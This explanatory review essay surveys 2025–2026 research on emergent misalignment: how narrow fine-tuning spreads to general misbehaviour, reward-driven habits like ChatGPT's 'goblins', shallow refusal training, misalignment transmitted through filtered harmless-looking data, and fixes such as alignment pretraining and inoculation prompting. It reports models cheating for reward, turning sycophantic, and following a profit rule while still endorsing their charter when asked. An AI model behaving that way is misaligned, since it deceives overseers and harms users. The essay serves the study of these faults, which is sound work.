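A dataset of bad medical advice is consistent with at least two rules. The narrow one is to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. The general one is to give bad advice about everything. People expect the narrow rule, and in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and co-authors argue that the general one is much easier for a model to reach. They compared the two with measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

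A toy model shows how a general rule could be more efficient, in the sense of needing a smaller change to the parameters. Let the push towards a bad answer be

$$ga+bm,$$

where $m$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The parameters $a$ and $b$ start at zero, and $g$ is how strongly the model already represents bad advice in general. All the training questions are medical, so the loss depends only on the sum $ga+b$. Call its value after training $s$. The narrow rule is $a=0$ and $b=s$, which fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent doesn't find it, because every step changes $a$ and $b$ in the ratio $g$ to 1. On a question that isn't medical, the push ends up at

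$$ga=\frac{g^2}{g^2+1}\,s.$$

If $g$ is 1, half of the bad behaviour carries over to other subjects. If $g$ is 3, 90% of it does, and the narrow rule would need a change about 3.2 times as large to reach the same training loss. The narrow rule would also be less stable, in the sense that random noise proportional to the size of each change would disturb its score about 3.2 times as much. Training on good answers to questions on other subjects would favour the narrow rule, because those answers penalise $a$ but not $b$.

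This all depends on whether the model already has a strong representation of general badness ($g$). Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text. They took the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and tested which ones could change the model's behaviour. Strengthening a feature they call the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

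This is good causal evidence that the feature influences misalignment. Calling it a persona is an interpretation based on the kinds of text that activate it. The reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned an alternative character, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning, which gives this interpretation some support.

Different fine-tuned models may also use the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model's activity in a misaligned direction, and three heads were among the top five in every copy. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original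 model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although these rates come from only nine prompts and the medical copy still showed a good deal of misalignment. A more serious limitation is that all three datasets consist of advice, so the copies could share a rule for giving harmful advice but not a general rule for being harmful.

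### Format, task and starting model

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by including data that doesn't look like advice. They rewrote datasets without changing the content, turning bad medical advice into functions that returned the same wrong answers, and insecure code into replies to people who wanted advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions in every comparison, by an average of 52.5%.

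Li and colleagues then compared the models' misalignment directions. A misalignment direction is the average difference in a model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models fine-tuned on different advice datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, they also found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

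The practical test was ablation, which means removing a direction from a model's activity. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, this Olmo model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%. If insecure code had taught the same general rule, removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model should also have reduced the rate, but it rose to 15.28%. This is one pair of models at one layer, but one counterexample is enough to refute a universal direction. Models fine-tuned on bad advice may still learn a rule that covers advice on many subjects.

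Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to the fine-tuning data. They measured distance in the original model's activity, before any fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

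The correlation makes the pattern look more consistent than it is for single questions, because the researchers averaged up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer with the best result. In the advice datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. A persona that becomes more active on familiar kinds of question would produce the same pattern, so the result is stronger evidence against a complete switch of character than against persona features in general.

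How close a request is to the training data seems to depend more on its task than on its subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers from a single combination of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. A model trained on bad medical tutoring therefore learns a rule that has more to do with tutoring than with medicine, even though people who call that dataset narrow are thinking of its subject.

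The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activity on each test question before fine-tuning, and from this alone they could explain 20% to 50% of the later variation in alignment scores between questions. Askin and colleagues worked with an artificial language and controlled the pretraining as well. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. When they raised the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, the effect of narrow fine-tuning on the hardest task spread about twice as far across subjects (15% instead of 7%). On the easiest task, the share made little difference.

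Some results don't fit the idea of a general bad rule well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real people's answers to chemistry questions, and even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Popular chemistry answers are not examples of bad behaviour, so erosion of earlier training may be part of the effect. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted bad financial advice equally well but did less damage elsewhere. With at least 200 test questions, no run with an equal or lower training loss was more than about 5 points better on a 100-point scale. This is consistent with a narrow rule that is hard to reach, but the test is weak because changing the schedule does nothing to favour that rule.

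The size of the effect also varies widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* applied one procedure to eight open models and 13 datasets, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to size, whereas Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable OpenAI models. Qwen3.8-27B scored lowest, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misalignment. Training on insecure code made the models more discriminatory, but their average score on the eight questions from the original study was 0.00.

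Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model so firmly that further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

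### The goblins

Reinforcement learning produced a far more harmless habit in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" became 52% more common. Both increased further with GPT-5.4, mostly in metaphors.

The creatures appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with it as without it. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. But OpenAI also audited the training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than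 for other answers to the same problems.

The habit then appeared outside the Nerdy style. OpenAI applied the reward only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Goblins could still be much rarer in those samples. If they had gone from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.04% of the rest, both shares would have quadrupled. In the simplified model of rewards, this happens when training strengthens one goblin feature that all styles share, because raising its parameter multiplies the odds of a goblin by the same factor in every style. A rule that applied only to the Nerdy style would have needed a feature for the combination of goblins and that style.

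Training on the model's own writing probably helped the habit spread. Developers often include model outputs in later fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The ordinary next-token loss teaches the model to produce these words, even without a reward. GPT-5.5 was never publicly available with the Nerdy style, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that style.

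OpenAI measured where the mentions of creatures occurred, which answers the reward favoured, and how mentions rose with and without the instructions. That the reward caused the spread is a convincing inference, but OpenAI describes no comparison run without the reward. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause, so we can't tell how much of its habit came from reused outputs and how much from the reward. We also don't know whether the grader favoured the creature words themselves or the playful answers in which they tended to appear, either of which would give the words a positive covariance with the reward.

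A text search can easily find goblins, but other traits can pass from model to model in data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that fine-tuning a model on number sequences written by a misaligned one could make it misaligned too, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a misaligned copy's answers to harmless requests, after filtering out any bad answers. The fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to an average of 57.6%. When they used the copy's answers to mathematics problems instead, the rate rose to 25.6%. The two models here started from the same model, as successive versions of a commercial model may also do.

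### What these cases share with pretraining

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice resembles the grammar experiments in which every training question fitted both the linear and the hierarchical rule. Here the expected rule is to give bad advice on medical questions, and the alternative is general misalignment, which means behaving badly on any subject. Both rules fit the training data, so the training loss doesn't favor either, and the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. General misalignment counts as a shortcut because it is the simpler rule, without the condition that the question be medical. A question about an unrelated subject tests which rule the model learned, because the two rules lead to different answers.

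But pretraining changes which rules are easy to learn. "Give harmful advice" would be an extremely complicated function for a network with random parameters. It can be easy for a pretrained model, which has already learned from text what harmful advice looks like. Measures such as sensitivity or the length of n-grams are therefore unlikely to predict how a fine-tuned model will generalise. The more successful predictions use the model's activity before fine-tuning.

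Narrow fine-tuning data also lacks the counterexamples that a large pretraining text usually contains. A set of 6,000 insecure programs includes no case of the model behaving well. Betley and colleagues report that when Wang and colleagues mixed secure code into the data, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a few counterexamples provided most of the remaining training signal.

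Reinforcement learning also differs from pretraining in that the model writes its own training examples. As a habit becomes more common, it appears in more of the answers that the grader scores, so an accidental preference can grow. Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign that this makes the outcome depend on the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training had made little difference in their supervised experiments with GPT-4o.

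The goblins are also only partly a case of a model learning the easiest of several rules that fit its training. OpenAI wanted playfulness, but the reward favoured creatures, so the model partly learned what it was rewarded for. Only the spread to other styles resembles emergent misalignment. Showing that the model learned the easier rule there requires a measure of ease that doesn't depend on the outcome. Li and colleagues have such a measure for questions, because they measured distance before fine-tuning. OpenAI's account includes none for the goblins, which the company investigated only after people had noticed them.

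## Whether alignment methods treat the cause or the symptom

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward only after people had noticed them. Biderman and colleagues think that AI researchers seldom trace a problem to its cause, even after noticing it. They accuse AI developers of leaving a model's faults to be fixed later, as film-makers do when they leave a problem on set for the editors to "fix in post".

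Two examples of treating the symptom come from image software. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model itself did not change. Google Photos misclassified Black people as apes, and after years of failed repairs Google stopped the software from recognizing primates at all.

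Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of whether researchers understand training, each harder than the last. The first is to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is to intervene when a training run is heading toward a bad result. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. Developers can already predict the training loss from a model's size and computing budget, but very little else. Biderman and colleagues also know of no training method that makes an image generator draw women in each profession as often as they work in it according to official statistics, since matching the training pictures to those statistics isn't enough. They add that passing the tests wouldn't prove understanding, because a developer could find a working recipe by trial and error.

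Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that good test results can't assure us that a model is safe in new situations. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data equally well, but some compute their answers in different ways, and those differences may appear only in situations that the tests left out. The 270 small transformers trained on brackets, for example, all did well on ordinary strings but followed different rules. Most alignment methods also work by changing the data that a model learns from, which shapes its internal workings only indirectly. According to the free-energy formula, training on limited data can favour a simpler, misaligned rule even when the intended behaviour fits the data best.

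This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't show how likely a well-tested model is to fail. That depends on how much new situations differ from the tests.

### How a correction can work without an explanation

Preference training needs no account of where a behaviour came from. In the usual method, people or another model compare answers, a reward model learns to score them, and reinforcement learning raises the score while a penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained self. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) derives the ideal result. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it amounts to

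$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the pretrained model's probability, $q$ is the probability after preference training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives a popular wrong answer the other 30%. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, training raises the share of right answers to 86% with $\beta=1$ and to 99% with $\beta=0.25$. The result is the same whether the mistake came from the training text, the objective or the optimizer.

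The formula also shows that such training never reduces the probability of the mistake to zero, and that it depends on the reward being right. The formula describes the ideal result for prompts used in training, so results on other prompts depend on how the network generalises. Filters and hidden instructions change the model even less, because they do not alter its parameters.

### Alignment in the first few words

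Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on complete refusals. Qi and co-authors found that this mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its reply, which researchers call shallow alignment. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites this finding among several signs that safety training after pretraining is fragile, along with evidence that a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo that training.

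Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the gradient, which shrinks as the correct token becomes more predictable. A pretrained model might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, so the gradient on that token's score has a size of 0.95, or one minus the probability. Even without safety training, the model can continue a refusal once it has begun, so it might give each later token a probability of 95%, which reduces the gradient to 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the later tokens are nearly certain, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient at the start of safety training.

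Real replies fit this assumption only loosely. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. That leaves a push of about one half on each later token, which is not negligible, and a long reply has many such tokens. Some of that push may only affect the choice between equally good wordings, in which case the decision to refuse would still be concentrated at the start, but the proof doesn't establish this for ordinary text.

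Refusals can be fragile because the training data contain complete refusals but no replies that begin badly and then recover, so the loss doesn't train the model to recover. Lyu and colleagues therefore made a model more robust by adding training examples in which it has to return to a refusal after a bad partial reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment before it commits to a decision, so training changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment and not only at its first tokens. Both remedies follow from a diagnosis, as Biderman and colleagues would want, although both still come after pretraining.

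### The case for fixing it in post

Engineers can reply that their methods work. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how a network's structure affects its generalisation. Newer models no longer show many of the failures that researchers found in older ones, and in most cases nobody had to explain the failure before it disappeared.

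Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of steam power. People built the first engines by trial and error, but as engineers raised the pressure, fatal accidents led to official investigations, and making engines safe came to require thermodynamics. The comparison supports both sides, because steam engines were useful long before the theory existed. It favours theory mainly if advanced AI will operate far outside the conditions in which developers test it, or if the first serious accident would be too severe to learn from.

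Others doubt that a useful theory is possible, because training involves chance, networks are enormous, and the neurons that carry out a task vary from run to run. Biderman and colleagues reply that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and that a rough theory is useful if it predicts better than an after-the-fact description. Scaling laws meet that standard when predicting loss. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. The contradictory measures of simplicity partly support that pessimism.

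The most practical argument for treating symptoms is that people already use these models, so developers have to reduce harm now. Biderman and colleagues accept this, and want research on training to supplement the safeguards. The two sides mainly disagree about how to divide effort. Zhong gives a reason to put more effort into causes: the basic recipe for pretraining has hardly changed, so whatever produces persistent defects in today's models will probably affect their successors too.

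### Changing what a model reads about AI

The charge of treating only the symptom is weaker against methods that act before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models misbehave partly because their training text is full of descriptions of AI systems misbehaving. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

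The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 short scenarios. They had written the artificial documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios. They held out the rest, which were based on a textbook, to test generalisation.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
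| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned too little about such situations, whereas the added documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The advantage remained after identical post-training. When the prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training was nearly as effective and used about a tenth as many artificial tokens. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

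The four models differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on, so this is good evidence that such text affects their choices. However, the evidence comes from one run per condition and from questions with two options. The questions are also easy for a strong commercial model, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time with a similar prompt. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which contradicts the simplest version of the theory.

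The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and every one became broadly misaligned. No kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. Perhaps the documents change how a model normally behaves without making the general rule of giving bad advice any harder to learn, since a model that has read about AI systems rejecting bad options still represents those options.

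### Two per cent of the examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training data conflict with earlier data. In their fictional setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which both methods led to the same choice. On tests where the two methods led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

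The researchers then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, yet in conversation it knew the charter as well as before and endorsed it about as often. A developer who relied on interviewing the model would have missed the change, which is the danger Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe.

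Baines and colleagues call the earlier training brittle, but fine-tuning rewarded the model for switching from the charter to the profit rule. The profit rule fits all 8,192 decisions, while the charter fits only 98% of them. A model that followed the charter with 99% confidence would have a loss of 4.6 nats on each of the other 2%, which would add about 0.09 nats to its average loss. The result shows that earlier documents can determine which rule a model learns when several fit the later data equally well, but may not protect the intended rule from a few bad examples. This is still a serious limitation, because real post-training data probably contain some bad examples.

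The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate. When it demonstrated only five of the seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described those two rules without worked examples.

The training method also mattered. In another Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could copy only public versions of the method, and they acknowledge that AI companies may use better ones.

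### The order of pretraining

Developers can also change when a model sees its data. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Four examples in each prompt showed which task applied. In the balanced condition, both tasks were equally common throughout training. In the imbalanced condition, copying the last symbol made up 90% of the data at first and gradually fell to 50%. All 100 imbalanced runs learned to do both tasks on new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 balanced runs.

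The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The balanced models often refused both, especially early in fine-tuning, while the imbalanced models rarely refused the wrong one. When the researchers switched off the second attention layer, the imbalanced models' accuracy fell to 2% when copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% when copying the last. The balanced models' accuracy fell to 52% and 43%, so both tasks had depended on that layer. This suggests that fine-tuning can more easily suppress one behaviour if the network handles it separately.

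A second experiment used an artificial language with rules such as "Bob must be a builder". Some models were pretrained on text in which a constant 40% of sentences broke the rules, and for others the share rose from 5% to 80%. After fine-tuning on correct sentences, both groups wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences in an ordinary test. But when prompts triggered a particular rule, the models pretrained on the constant share gave more probability to breaking it than the others did, so the ordinary test had not revealed a difference that came from pretraining.

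These networks are tiny, whereas a language model learns thousands of overlapping tasks that would be hard to put in order. In the closest test on language models, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) removed or rephrased harmful text, beginning at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of the tokens (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the most robust models, and the benefit was clearest after harmless fine-tuning. Beginning at the start worked better when the software also steered the model towards safer text during generation. The best timing therefore depends on how people will use the model, and no theory yet predicts it.

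### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to control what a model learns from fine-tuning by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. In the simplest case, the training answers to mathematics questions are all in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants only the capitals. The researchers add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and leave it out after training. The finished model answers in English, often in capitals.

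They explain this by the same weakening of the gradient that may make refusals shallow. Without the instruction, a Spanish answer to an English question is unlikely, so training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish in general. With the instruction, Spanish is already likely. If the probability of the first Spanish word rises from 1% to 95%, the push towards that word falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals are still unlikely, so the model learns them.

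The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks and on eccentric tastes in art and music, each of which normally causes some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched instruction that left this out did not. Tan and colleagues think a user's request for insecure code limits broad misalignment in the same way.

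To test this explanation directly, the researchers taught a small model to answer in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". An inoculation that relied on these associations worked only after this training, so the effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with the instruction.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and co-authors, reports that instructions that elicit more of the bad behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards, so developers can predict which instructions will work best without a full training run. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions used against emergent misalignment often failed to elicit it in the original model, perhaps because the model refused. If an instruction has to elicit a fault to suppress it, the method may be least reliable for faults that earlier safety training has already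 hidden.

Inoculation doesn't erase the unwanted behaviour either. Some instructions can still bring out broad misalignment in the finished model, including some that developers never used in training and that don't ask for misaligned behaviour. Tan and colleagues can't fully explain this. Developers also have to know which fault to name, and nobody was looking for emergent misalignment when it first appeared.

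### When consistency entrenches a fault

Consistency training shows how a general-purpose correction can make a fault worse. It trains a model to agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt, and needs no correct answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the objective as

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

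where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting the prompt $x$ or of sampling a reply, $f_\theta$ is the model's output or internal activity, and $d$ measures the disagreement. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are right. A model that flatters every user in the same way has a loss of zero.

Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. The strongest method, activation consistency, trains the model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue matches its activity on the same prompt without the cue.

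| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods | Average change with activation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to earn a reward | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on a misleading clue | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

The sycophantic models had learned from conversations in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. This data fit both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". The models learned to agree, and most of the consistency training strengthened that habit. Sycophantic replies follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while ways of cheating vary from task to task, so consistency training may preserve sycophancy but disrupt cheating.

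A control experiment partly supports this explanation. Retraining models on their own most likely answers reduced cheating by 7.1 points and barely affected sycophancy (−0.7 points), but having models revise their answers before retraining increased sycophancy by 7.8 points. The harm also depended on the starting model. Among Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained versions but hardly changed it in the versions trained to follow instructions, so ordinary post-training was a useful protection here.

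### How fair the charge is in late 2026

Filters and hidden instructions treat only the symptom. Preference training goes somewhat further because it changes the model's parameters, though often less deeply than the model's answers suggest. Inoculation prompting clearly does more than treat the symptom, since it changes what the model learns from the same answers, and researchers have tested an explanation for how it works.

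The field has made early progress on prediction, one of the three tests that Biderman and colleagues propose. Developers can estimate which inoculation will work, and AI forecasters can predict many side effects of fine-tuning from the dataset and past results. Intervention during training is less advanced. OpenAI, for example, found the cause of the goblins only after it had started training the next model. None of these methods meets the standard for design. Alignment pretraining comes closest, but its developers can't explain several of their results, and a few contrary examples can reverse the effect of similar training.

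Most of this work also concerns how models behave as assistants. Far less covers the rules they learn from next-token prediction, such as how to add numbers or choose pronouns. Researchers failed to restore a lost pronoun rule by adding evidence to the training text. In Africa and Mani's study, consistency training had no systematic effect on the fault that most resembles an ordinary shortcut. For rules of this kind, developers mostly rely on larger models, more data and written reasoning, which often improve the answers without showing why the model learned the shortcut.
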